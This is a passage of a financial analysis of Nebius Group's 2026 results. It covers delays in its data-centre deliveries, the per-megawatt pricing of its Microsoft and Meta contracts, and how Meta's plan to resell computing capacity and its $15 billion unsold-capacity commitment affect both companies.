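| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Adjusted EBITDA | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 399.0 | 75% | 129.5 | −128.0 |
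| Second quarter | 582.3 | 46% | 236.2 | −176 |
| Third quarter | 980.8 | 68% | 465.8 | 50.4 |
| Fourth quarter (implied) | 1,038 | 6% | | |

Nebius's net profit is a poor measure of how its cloud business performed. The company reported a net profit of $621.2 million for the first quarter, but only because it revalued its stakes in other companies up by $780.6 million. In the third quarter it made an operating profit but had a net loss of $37.5 million, which 智通财经 attributes mainly to $112.5 million of interest and the one-off cost of getting noteholders to convert.

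In May Nebius forecast revenue of $3.0–3.4 billion for 2026. Management described the company as sold out, and its pipeline of potential deals had grown about 3.5 times in a quarter, according to MarketBeat (2026). Customers had already committed to part of the capacity planned for 2027, and Volozh named Meta as one of them. Nebius had also increased its contracted power from more than 2 gigawatts to more than 3.5 gigawatts since its previous report, according to Barchart's *Nebius Group Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

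In August Nebius kept its revenue forecast, although second-quarter revenue was about $25 million above analysts' expectations. It also kept its year-end target of $7–9 billion in annualized run-rate revenue (ARR). According to 金融界, Nebius planned to add more than 1 gigawatt of capacity a year from 2027.

In November Nebius lowered its expectations for 2026 to the bottom of its range and gave its first forecast for 2027, revenue of $12–13 billion. ServerNews reports that four more sites started earning revenue in the third quarter, but growth was still expected to almost stop in the fourth.

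That makes the ARR target look out of reach for December. Nebius earned an average of $327 million a month in the third quarter. If October and November only match that, and the year ends at $3.0 billion, December will bring in about $384 million, or $4.6 billion annualized. At the middle of the old range, $3.2 billion, the same calculation gives almost exactly $7 billion. (Nebius could still report a higher figure if large clusters start in the last days of December and it annualizes their first few days of revenue.)

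The 2027 forecast requires much faster growth. Starting from quarterly revenue of $1.04 billion, Nebius would need equal increases of about $835 million each quarter to reach $12.5 billion for the year. The largest quarterly increase so far, in the third quarter of 2026, was just under $400 million.

Meta's dedicated capacity accounts for a fairly small part of that forecast. On the two illustrative delivery schedules used earlier, it would bring in $0.8–1.3 billion in 2027, or 6–10% of the total. On the faster schedule, a three-month delay to every tranche would reduce that revenue by about $550 million. Nebius could absorb the loss within its forecast range, which is $1 billion wide, but not if several other customers' clusters were also late.

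### The late data centres

The delays affect data centres that other companies build or own. Nebius moved some of the capacity at these sites from 2026 to the first half of 2027, including later phases of its New Jersey project. It owns most of the power it has contracted, but much of the capacity it expected to open in 2026 was in buildings it doesn't control.

*Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report, attributes the delays to missing power connections. If a landlord finishes a building before the electricity is connected, Nebius cannot test the cooling or start the machines. If Nebius has already bought the chips, it also pays interest on them while they earn nothing.

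Nebius has not disclosed how many megawatts are late, but the change in its forecast allows a rough estimate. Lowering the forecast from the middle of the range to the bottom removes $200 million of revenue. At Nebius's 2026 average of $12 million per megawatt a year, 100 megawatts would earn that much in two months, or 50 megawatts in four. The delay could be larger, because third-quarter revenue was better than analysts expected and may have made up for some of the loss.

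*Vineland Planning Board Approves Phase 2 Expansion, Clearing Path For Nebius Group* (Scott, 2026) reports that the local planning board approved the second phase of the New Jersey site only on 17 August. That left Nebius four and a half months to get any capacity that depended on this approval running by the end of the year. Installing the clusters and bringing the customer on takes a few months even in a finished building with electricity, so a delay into 2027 was already likely at the time of the vote unless much of the construction was complete.

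Nebius is supplying Microsoft from Vineland, but Microsoft had other late suppliers as well. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that delays at neoclouds had kept the company's spending on AI infrastructure below plan, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5 billion. It records some long leases as purchases when they begin, so delays in rented capacity can reduce its capital expenditure. The $5 billion covers several suppliers, so it doesn't measure the effect of Nebius's delays alone.

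### Did Microsoft already have its full order?

Nebius had promised to deliver all of Microsoft's tranches by the end of 2026. Nebius's revenue makes it very unlikely that Microsoft had received the whole order by August, but Microsoft could have received everything due by then, with later phases still to come.

Microsoft's $17.4 billion contract should bring in about $870 million a quarter once every tranche is running, and Meta's November 2025 order brings in another $145 million. The total of about $1.015 billion would leave only about $23 million of the implied fourth-quarter revenue to come from all other customers combined. Those customers paid about $131 million in the third quarter of 2025, before Nebius delivered anything to Microsoft or Meta, and they have signed far larger contracts since.

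Microsoft was paying at most 88% of its full average fee in the fourth quarter, even if the other customers had not grown. "Delivered" can also mean that Nebius has handed over machines that Microsoft has yet to accept and pay for. Either way, Nebius was not earning money from part of the contract in late 2026, which fits the delay to the later New Jersey phases.

Nebius's management said that the customer contracts for the late capacity remained in force. This suggests that the delay had not reduced the total contract value, but Microsoft could still claim damages for the delay or drop a late tranche.

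A customer that cancelled one of these contracts would give up cheap capacity. Microsoft pays perhaps $12 million a year per megawatt, less than half what Nebius charged new customers in the third quarter. As long as the shortage lasts, a cancellation might increase Nebius's revenue, though it would make borrowing harder.

But Microsoft may care more about certainty than price. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that Microsoft was reviewing data-centre projects linked to Nebius and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, dropping some developments it considered risky, and deciding whether to sign new cloud agreements. The article does not report that Microsoft dropped any Nebius project.

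On 2 December, residents of Vineland filed a federal class action over the generators at Nebius's data centre there. The lawsuit would endanger the $17.4 billion Microsoft contract only if a court restricted the generators and Nebius then lacked enough other electricity to run Microsoft's machines. *Federal Lawsuit Over Generators* (Scott, 2026) therefore overstates the risk by presenting the whole contract as in danger. However, if Vineland is one of the sites still waiting for a power connection, it may need its generators for longer than planned.

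### Whether the delay reaches Meta's Orders

Nebius has not named the sites meant for Meta's dedicated capacity, so outsiders can't match a late building to one of Meta's Orders. The dates suggest that the late capacity is mostly separate from Meta's, since it was due in 2026 and Nebius promised Meta its first tranche in early 2027. The New Jersey phases are also at least partly for Microsoft.

Nebius's own two large American sites are the obvious candidates for some of Meta's clusters. One is in Pennsylvania, and the other is presumably the planned "AI factory" in Independence, Missouri, which w.media's *Nebius Q1 2026 revenue soars on AI and cloud demand* (2026) showed in a concept image in May. Nebius announced the Pennsylvania land and power only that month. At Vineland, Nebius delivered Microsoft's first tranche nine months after signing for the site in February 2025. At that pace, the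 first delivery in Pennsylvania would come around February 2027, but a developer built Vineland, and Nebius would have to match that speed on its own.

The delay could still affect Meta indirectly. Nebius already planned to install much more capacity in the first half of 2027 than in all of 2026, and it now has to install the late capacity as well. Its engineers can commission only a limited number of clusters at once. If Nebius falls behind, it will have to decide whether to delay capacity for Microsoft, Meta or a better-paying cloud customer.

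Nebius might also offer Microsoft machines at another site to avoid losing a late tranche. Those machines would have to come from capacity planned for someone else. The easiest to take would be clusters Nebius has not yet sold, possibly including those listed in Meta's unsold-capacity commitment, because no one would be waiting for them.

Early December 2026 is too soon to judge the Meta schedule, because "early 2027" could reasonably mean any date up to the end of March. The November delay is mainly evidence of how well Nebius predicts its openings. In August, when the planning board had not yet approved the second phase at Vineland, Nebius left its 2026 revenue forecast unchanged. Three months later it had to tell investors to expect revenue at the bottom of the range.

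### What a megawatt cost by the third quarter

Prices for Nebius's capacity rose throughout 2026.

| Contracts | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025, if it fills 300 megawatts | $11.6 million |
| Average across Nebius's 2026 capacity | $12 million |
| Four large AI cloud contracts, second quarter of 2026 | $20–25 million |
| Contracts signed in the third quarter of 2026 | More than $25 million |

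The increase partly reflects shorter contracts, extra software and newer chips. But the price rose again between the second and third quarters, when these factors can hardly have changed much, so the shortage must also explain a good part of the increase.

Nebius sold Meta capacity in March, before prices rose over the summer, so it can't charge Meta the new price for it. The table compares what Meta probably pays with what the same capacity would earn at $25 million per megawatt a year. It uses the range estimated earlier for the $12 billion of dedicated capacity.

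| Meta's price per megawatt | Capacity | Yearly difference | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 200 megawatts | $2.6 billion | $13 billion |
| $20 million | 120 megawatts | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |

At the low price, Nebius would give up more than the Orders are worth. But this comparison is unfair to the March agreement, because no customer has offered Nebius $25 million a year for five years. Suppose Nebius rented the same machines to a cloud customer for two years at $25 million a year, then had to find new customers for the other three. Those customers would need to pay only $3.3 million a year to match a Meta price of $12 million a year. If Meta's price were $20 million, they would need to pay $16.7 million a year for chips that were two years old and competing with two newer generations.

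If Meta pays close to $12 million, Nebius therefore made a poor bargain, unless prices collapse. If Meta pays close to $20 million, the agreement could easily turn out better than a series of shorter contracts. The agreement also helped Nebius sell billions of dollars of notes in March, and without that money Nebius would have had less capacity to sell at the summer's prices.

High prices also give Nebius a reason to deliver Meta's capacity late. At $45 million per megawatt a year, the middle of Volozh's August range for the shortest leases, 100 megawatts would earn $2.25 billion in half a year, compared with $600 million from Meta at $12 million. A 10% discount on Meta's first-year fees would cost Nebius only $120 million, so if the contract had no stronger penalty, Nebius could give the discount and still earn far more than by delivering on time.

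There is no sign that Nebius plans to do this. It would anger Meta, which accounts for more than a third of Nebius's contracted revenue, and Meta's undisclosed termination rights could make it very expensive. But the possibility shows why those termination rights matter more to Meta than the discount does.

The price rise helps both companies on the capacity covered by the $15 billion commitment, because Nebius can sell that capacity to cloud customers for more and Meta is less likely to have to buy it.

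### How much contracted revenue comes from Microsoft and Meta

Nebius had $37.5 billion of remaining performance obligations at the end of June and $38.7 billion at the end of September. Comparing these figures with the known contracts is enough to test whether they include Meta's $15 billion commitment.

Microsoft's contract, Meta's 2025 order and Meta's dedicated capacity were worth $32.3 billion at signing. Nebius's entire revenue from October 2025 to June 2026 was $1.2 billion, so at least $31.1 billion of those contracts was still to be earned at the end of June. Adding $15 billion would bring the total above $46 billion, far more than Nebius reported.

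At most, then, $6.4 billion of the June figure came from anything else. The four AI cloud contracts of the second quarter were worth more than $4 billion of that, and Nebius had many smaller customers too. It therefore probably left out the whole $15 billion. That makes sense under the accounting definition, because Meta owes nothing for capacity that Nebius sells to others. (The test assumes that Nebius counted the $12 billion in full. If it had not yet signed every dedicated Order by June, there could be room for part of the commitment.)

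In August, Nebius cited commitments of $40 billion or more. If that figure covers all customers, as 金融界 reports, rather than only those with strong credit ratings, it need not include any of the $15 billion either. Contracts signed in July and early August could then explain why it is slightly higher than the June obligations.

The next table gives estimates of each customer's share of the remaining performance obligations. Meta's figure is net of fees at $580 million a year for its 2025 order. The low end of Microsoft's range is net of the most it could have paid so far, assuming that other customers never paid less than they did in the third quarter of 2025, and the high end assumes it has paid nothing.

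| Customer | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $16.9–17.4 billion (45–46%) | $16.2–17.4 billion (42–45%) |
| Meta | $14.6 billion (39%) | $14.5 billion (37%) |
| All others | $5.5–6.0 billion (15–16%) | $6.8–8.0 billion (18–21%) |

Microsoft and Meta accounted for about four-fifths of the revenue Nebius had under contract in September. Their share has probably fallen since, because Nebius seems to have signed about $9.8 billion of new contracts in October and November. If all of those contracts were with other customers, their share would drop to roughly 65%.

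Microsoft and Meta's share of revenue in 2027 should be lower still, because their contracts last longer than most. At full rates, Microsoft would pay about $3.5 billion and Meta would pay $1.4–1.9 billion for its old and new clusters. Together, that is 39–43% of $12.5 billion, the midpoint of Nebius's forecast. To reach that midpoint, Nebius would need more than $7 billion from other customers, about as much as they had under contract in September for all future years combined.

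The contracts Nebius held in September, including those with Microsoft and Meta, are not enough to reach its 2027 forecast. It also needs the contracts it signed in the autumn, and probably has to sell some of the 2027 capacity it was still holding back. Demand in November was strong enough for that, but finishing enough buildings on time is harder.

### Large customers against young ones

Reflection AI, an AI model developer founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, is one of the newer customers. In July it agreed to buy more than $1 billion of computing on clusters of Nvidia's GB300 chips through 2029, according to 金融界's *又一产业链硬核证据反击“AI算力过剩论”! 新云领军者Nebius(NBIS.US)10亿美元长约锁定至2029年* (2026). If the contract runs for about three years at $20–25 million per megawatt a year, it needs only 13 to 17 megawatts. Meta's dedicated capacity is probably about ten times that.

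Nebius would need about 17 contracts of that size to replace Microsoft's. With a wider range of customers, it would be hurt less if any one of them left or demanded a lower price. Microsoft and Meta are also building their own data centres, so either might not renew in 2031 or 2032. A young AI company has less choice because it can't afford to build at that scale.

Reflection may also be unable to afford the rent. Before the Nebius deal, it was reportedly in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation. The Nebius contract would take at least 40% of the money raised, and in June Reflection also signed a deal worth several billion dollars with SpaceX for access to the same type of chip. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, it will have to raise more money from investors to pay both suppliers through 2029. By contrast, about eight days of the cash Meta's business generated in 2025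 would cover its full $2.4 billion annual payment for dedicated capacity.

Replacing large customers with start-ups would create a different kind of concentration, because investors could lose confidence in all the start-ups at once. If ten start-ups each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, and their failures are unrelated, Nebius would lose one every two years on average and could easily rent out the machines again. But in a funding crisis, five might fail in the same month, when nobody else wanted the capacity.

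Prepayments, short payback periods and more established customers such as Databricks reduce this risk for Nebius. Microsoft and Meta can pay, so the main risk in their contracts is that Nebius fails to deliver, which could let them cancel tranches or lead them to refuse to sign more. Evidence from 2026 suggests that late buildings were the more immediate danger.

### Why the shares rose in August and fell in November

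Nebius's shares rose 34% on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026). That was more than twice the 15% rise on the day of the Meta agreement.

The price of $20–25 million per megawatt, together with Nebius's statement that it could sell all its 2027 capacity on those terms, explains investors' reaction better than the $25 million revenue surprise, which was much too small. Every 100 megawatts sold at $22.5 million per megawatt instead of $12 million would add about $1 billion a year to revenue, with little additional equipment cost. The four contracts behind those prices were worth a fraction of the Meta agreement, so investors seem to have cared more about what Nebius could charge than about how much it had sold. CoreWeave had also reported strong demand the day before.

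The third-quarter results, reported on 12 November, were better relative to forecasts. Revenue beat analysts' expectations by 8%, adjusted EBITDA was $465.8 million against an expected $357.4 million, and Nebius reported an adjusted net profit of $90.9 million where analysts had expected a loss of $271.4 million. The shares still fell, closing at $128.64, and *Bauverzug* reported another double-digit percentage drop.

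Morgan Stanley's analysts kept their neutral rating and $144 target, about 12% above that close, according to 金融界's *AI算力需求强劲难掩数据中心交付延迟风险 大摩维持Nebius(NBIS.US)“持股观望”评级及144美元目标价* (2026). They accepted that demand and prices were still rising, but worried about Nebius's ability to build data centres and install machines on time, and about how it would raise the money for its spending plans.

The two worries are connected because a site that opens three months late delays Nebius's fees by three months, and probably any loan secured on them, while the company must still pay for its 2027 expansion. A modest delay in revenue can therefore force it to sell shares or borrow on worse terms. Microsoft's review of its neocloud projects, reported days earlier, made it harder to dismiss the late New Jersey phases as a matter of timing.

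The fall left the shares about 1% below their close on 16 March, the day Nebius announced the Meta agreement. Nebius's quarterly revenue had grown about two and a half times since the first quarter, and new customers were paying roughly twice its 2026 average per megawatt.

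## Meta as both buyer and seller of capacity since April 2026

Meta signed more contracts for computing capacity after its agreement with Nebius, several of them larger. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was also planning to sell capacity, which would make it compete with the companies it rents from.

### New contracts and a larger Hyperion

On 9 April CoreWeave (2026) announced another order from Meta, worth about $21 billion through December 2032. CoreWeave will supply the capacity from several sites and include some of the first Vera Rubin systems. Meta will use it for inference (running trained models). StorageNewsletter reports that Meta's payments run from 2027 to 2032, so they would average about $3.5 billion a year, compared with $2.4 billion for the dedicated capacity from Nebius. CoreWeave put its total contracts with Meta at $35 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CoreWeave,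 Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026).

In April Meta also signed multi-year infrastructure contracts worth about $24 billion, but did not name the suppliers. These probably don't include the CoreWeave order, because CoreWeave had already included it in its backlog on 31 March.

In June Meta contracted for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power from the data-centre company Crusoe, at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). That is eight to thirteen times the capacity Meta has probably reserved with Nebius. On 28 July Meta announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

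Meta also enlarged Hyperion, its Louisiana campus. In mid-July, 金融界's *又一产业链硬核证据反击“AI算力过剩论* (2026) reported that the planned investment had grown from the $10 billion Meta first announced to more than $50 billion, and planned capacity from just over 2 gigawatts to 5. At Nebius's cost of roughly $40 million per megawatt, 5 gigawatts of finished capacity would cost about $200 billion, so the $50 billion figure probably excludes most of the cost of the chips.

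### Higher spending and longer commitments

In January, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for 2026. It raised the forecast in April and then raised the bottom of the range twice more. The table shows each forecast with the results Meta published alongside it. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure. The figures come from Meta (2026) for the first quarter, Meta (2026) for the second, and 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026) for the third.

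| Forecast published | Capital expenditure forecast for 2026 | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Free cash flow in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $125–145 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| July | $130–145 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| October | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so the October forecast implies another $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter. Its operations brought in about $32–33 billion in cash in each of the first three quarters. Even if they bring in $40 billion in the fourth, free cash flow would be between −$9 billion and −$19 billion.

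Capital expenditure leaves out rented cloud capacity and most future lease payments, which have grown faster. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* gives the figures for the end of June from Meta's quarterly filing (in billions of dollars):

| Date | Contractual commitments | Leases not yet begun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 131.1 | 103.8 | 234.8 |
| 31 March 2026 | 237.7 | 182.9 | 420.6 |
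| 30 June 2026 | 349.3 | 279.0 | 628.3 |

In July Meta signed another $68 billion of data-centre leases, which it expects to begin in 2027 and 2028. Some of the leases last up to 30 years, so payment of these totals will extend well beyond the next few years. Meta's commitments grew by almost $400 billion in six months, and the firm part of the Nebius agreement accounts for only 3% of that increase.

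The March filing also appears to describe Meta's commitment to buy unsold capacity. Meta disclosed "contingent obligations" to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, an amount that may fall if the provider can sell the capacity to other customers. Meta did not name the provider, but the terms match those of the Nebius agreement, and adding the $12 billion of dedicated capacity gives $26.72 billion, close to the $27 billion that Nebius announced. Meta reported this obligation separately from its $237.67 billion of firm commitments, which supports reading it as a duty that depends on Nebius's sales rather than an option for Meta.

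### The reports of July 2026

On 1 July Bloomberg and CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to rent out spare computing capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). Reuters' *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI capacity, Bloomberg News reports* noted that the plans were still in development and could change. Meta declined to comment.

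Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* describes two services that Meta was considering. It could sell developers access to AI models running on its machines, including its own Muse Spark, much as Amazon does with Bedrock, or it could sell raw capacity, as CoreWeave does. Selling raw capacity would compete directly with Nebius's main business, while selling model access would compete more with Token Factory, the Nebius service that runs openly available models.

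Nebius shares closed 17% lower that day and CoreWeave's 13.9% lower, while Meta's rose 8.8%. (Reuters gave falls of 12.4% and 10.8% because it reported earlier in the day.) Nebius shares fell by a slightly larger percentage than they had risen on the day of the Meta agreement, although no customer had cancelled anything.

Investors had reason to worry both that Meta might take customers from the neoclouds and that it might buy less capacity from them. The second risk was about equal for Nebius and CoreWeave, since Meta accounted for 39% of Nebius's contracted revenue at the end of June and roughly a third of CoreWeave's backlog in March. The larger fall in Nebius's shares may simply reflect their volatility.

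Tom's Hardware also reported that Meta had agreed to pay neoclouds roughly $48 billion. This matches the sum of the new $21 billion CoreWeave order and the Nebius agreement's full headline value of $27 billion. If that is how the figure was calculated, it includes about $15 billion that Meta may never owe and omits Meta's 2025 orders. Counting only firm orders from both years gives about $50 billion, which is close to the reported total.

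Mark Zuckerberg confirmed on 9 July that Meta was exploring the idea and said that an AI cloud business "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

### Offers above what Meta had paid

On 29 July, Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company was getting many offers for its computing capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He still described direct sales only as a possibility.

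A JP Morgan analyst asked why Meta was buying capacity from outside companies if others wanted to buy Meta's. The analyst suggested that the reason might be timing, or that some chips suited training better and others inference. Zuckerberg instead said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", inside Meta or outside it, and that Meta had to balance making money now against developing products for later. He thought it would be foolish to sell all the capacity for a short-term profit, because he expected much higher margins from selling AI services that run on it.

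Susan Li said on the same call that Meta was short of capacity and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. She said Meta could profitably use more machines even in its existing business. She also presented direct sales as a way to help pay for construction while keeping the capacity available for when Meta needed it. Keeping it available would favour short rentals, for which Nebius also charges the most per megawatt.

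Zuckerberg did not disclose who made the offers, how much capacity they covered or for how long. An offer is weaker evidence than a sale, and he had an interest in persuading investors that Meta's spending was safe. But the claim is easy to believe, because Nebius's own prices roughly doubled after Meta signed its 2025 and March 2026 contracts. Almost anyone who had secured capacity before the increase could have sold it at a profit in July.

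Meta was already selling access to its models by the time of the call. Developers could use Muse Spark 1.1 through a public interface, and those in the United States could also use it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in October. In his written statement with the third-quarter results, Zuckerberg mentioned the new model and said that Meta's investments were paying off, but did not mention selling capacity (Meta, 2026). Meta does not appear to have announced any customer for raw capacity by early December.

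### Whether Meta may resell what it rents from Nebius

Neither company has disclosed whether Meta may resell capacity it rents from Nebius. Nebius's summary of the agreement neither permits nor forbids resale, and Zuckerberg did not distinguish between machines Meta owns and machines it rents.

If Meta could resell the dedicated capacity at the prices Nebius charged new customers in the third quarter, it would take in $0.6–2.6 billion a year more than it probably pays for that capacity. Nebius therefore had a good reason to ask for a ban on resale, though prices had not yet risen that far when the companies negotiated.

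A ban on subletting might not achieve much, because Meta could run its own work on Nebius's machines and rent out the machines this frees in its own data centres. Suppose Meta has 500 megawatts of its own and rents 150 from Nebius, but needs only 550 in total. It can use all 150 megawatts from Nebius and 400 of its own, then sell the other 100 without subletting anything. This has practical limits, since customers want complete clusters with the right chips and moving large amounts of data takes time, but a company of Meta's size can work around them more easily than most.

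Selling access to Muse Spark raises a similar problem. An outside developer who pays Meta to use the model is buying a finished service, even if the model runs on Nebius's chips. A contract could forbid such sales too, but the ban would make the capacity much less useful to a company that wants to sell AI products.

### Evidence for a glut

Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took the July plan as a sign that Meta did not have enough use for its own AI models after spending heavily on data centres, often with borrowed money. Meta's results partly support this. Li listed payments for other companies' AI models among the main reasons expenses grew in the second quarter, so Meta was buying outside AI services while preparing to sell its own. Zuckerberg's personal agents, meant to work for users around the clock, had not been released. However, daily users of the Meta AI assistant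 had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it with Muse Spark.

Meta is large enough to affect the market. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that it had accumulated 20 gigawatts of capacity and would bring another 14 online over the next few years, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026), but 金融界 reports that Meta plans to reach 14 gigawatts in total in 2027. The higher estimate probably includes sites and power that Meta has not yet built on. A tenth of even the lower estimate would be 1.4 gigawatts, more than all the power Nebius expected to have connected at the end of 2026.

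The rest of the industry is building at a similar pace. Melissa Otto of S&P Global put spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expected $1.2 trillion in 2027, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Much of the capacity this money is paying for has not opened yet, so the shortage in 2026 could be followed by a glut in 2029.

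### Evidence for a shortage

The best evidence for a shortage is the prices customers paid. Nebius's prices rose again in the third quarter, after investors had heard about Meta's plan. If Meta's spare capacity had reflected a general surplus, Nebius would probably have had to offer discounts.

金融界 argues that a company expecting weak demand would not enlarge its data centres while starting a cloud business. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Meta had contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of cloud and leased data-centre capacity in the first half of 2026. Meta's expansion is good evidence that it expects strong demand, but it could be wrong. Gluts happen when many companies expand at once because they all expect demand to continue.

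Capacity's *Meta's $48bn cloud question* (2026) contrasts a lasting threat to the neoclouds with a temporary mismatch at Meta. Such a mismatch could easily arise if training a large model occupied a cluster for months and then left it partly idle until the next model was ready. A new data centre may also open before the product it was meant for. Meta could earn money by renting out the machines in the meantime, and this would not show that it had built too much.

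The word "excess" is confusing here because Meta can have spare machines while the market as a whole is short of them. The offers Zuckerberg described are evidence about the market, but they don't show whether Meta needs all its own capacity, since a company with no spare machines could receive the same offers. The evidence for 2026 clearly favours a shortage. Meta could still become a serious competitor during one, because high prices would give it a reason to sell.

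There is less evidence about the years from 2028 on, which matter more for the commitment to Nebius. Li said longer-term demand was harder to predict. Meta is securing land and power for those years now but postponing the decision to buy chips.

### What the $15 billion would mean in each case

Meta's position depends on both the wider market and its own needs:

| Market | Meta needs more capacity | Meta has capacity to spare |
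|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Nebius sells to others, and Meta has to look elsewhere at high prices | Nebius sells to others, and Meta can rent out its own spare machines at a profit |
| Glut | Meta has to buy from Nebius and can use the machines, but may pay more than the market price | Meta has to buy machines it doesn't need and can resell them only at a loss |

In 2026 both companies were in the top row. Nebius most needs the commitment to cover the bottom-right case, which is also where Meta would most regret having made it.

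If Meta has to buy all $14.72 billion of capacity, or $2.94 billion a year, has no use for any of it, and can resell it for a third of that price, it would lose just under $2 billion a year. If the contract forbids resale and Meta has no work of its own to move onto that capacity, it would lose the whole $2.94 billion a year.

The loss would probably be smaller in practice. The listed clusters probably amount to 150 to 250 megawatts, or 1–2% of the 14 gigawatts that Meta plans for 2027. As long as Meta is growing or replacing old chips, it could use Nebius's machines and buy slightly fewer of its own. But the five-year commitment runs from when Nebius deploys each cluster, so by 2031 Meta might be paying for chips it would otherwise have retired.

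Meta's own sales could also add to its bill. If it rented out 50 spare megawatts during a glut for $8 million per megawatt a year, it would earn $400 million a year. But if the customer would otherwise have chosen one of the listed Nebius clusters, Nebius would be left with 50 unsold megawatts. At a price of $12 million per megawatt, Meta would owe Nebius $600 million for them, leaving it $200 million worse off than if it had kept its own machines idle. Most of Meta's customers would come from other suppliers, however. At a one-in-four chance that the customer would have chosen a listed cluster, the expected extra bill would be $150 million, and the sale would still be worthwhile. The commitment therefore gives Meta a reason not to target Nebius's customers, but little reason to stop selling capacity.

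In a severe glut, the commitment would cover only part of Nebius's losses, because Nebius plans to add more than a gigawatt a year from 2027, mostly outside the listed clusters, and would have to rent out much of that capacity at whatever price it could get.

### Whether Meta could pay

Meta's operations brought in $96.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $129 billion. The full commitment would take a little over 2% of that. A fall in demand for AI computing would not necessarily reduce Meta's advertising revenue. Meta Platforms, Inc. signed the agreement itself, so Nebius has a claim on the parent company.

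Meta's finances have weakened since it signed the Nebius agreement, though. At the end of 2025 it had $22.9 billion more in cash and securities than in debt. By the end of June 2026 the difference was $6.6 billion, with $90.3 billion of cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. Its cash would have fallen in the second quarter if it hadn't raised $24.9 billion from new debt.

Meta also faces large legal costs. In the third quarter it recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American states over young people's safety, under which it may pay about $18 billion over ten years. On 21 October a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which is more than its commitment to buy unsold capacity. Meta plans to appeal. To raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, it plans a new class of non-voting shares, according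 to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

The pressure could increase in 2027. In July, Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast that Meta's capital expenditure would reach $225 billion in 2027 and $250 billion in 2028, according to 金融界. If operations continued to bring in $129 billion a year, Meta would need almost $100 billion from lenders, partners and shareholders in 2027. If a glut began after two such years, Meta would have far more debt than it has now.

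Meta would probably still be able to pay Nebius. Its operating cash flow already accounts for its current cloud bills, and free cash flow turned negative only because of capital expenditure, much of which Meta could cut by not buying more chips. Cutting capital expenditure by about 2% from the third-quarter rate would free enough to cover the full Nebius commitment. But Meta has less room than it had in March because it has $628 billion of leases and contracts that it can't simply cancel. A glut would reduce the value of many of them at the same time, and Nebius would be one of many suppliers waiting for payment.

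### Whether Meta would want to pay

A contract dispute is a more likely danger to Nebius than Meta being unable to pay. In a capacity glut, Meta could save billions of dollars by disputing what the published terms leave unclear, such as how hard Nebius must try to find other customers. Nebius would need the money quickly to pay its own debts, while Meta could afford a long lawsuit, so Nebius might have to settle for less than it was owed.

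Meta has reason to honor its commitments. It depends on dozens of landlords, builders and equipment makers, and if it escaped one commitment on a technicality, the others would probably ask for more money in advance. At least one supplier already has such protection, through the $5 billion in cash that Meta had restricted by March. Meta's total restricted cash rose from $3.2 billion at the start of the year to $13.8 billion by the end of June. Nebius has not disclosed any similar deposit for the unsold-capacity commitment.
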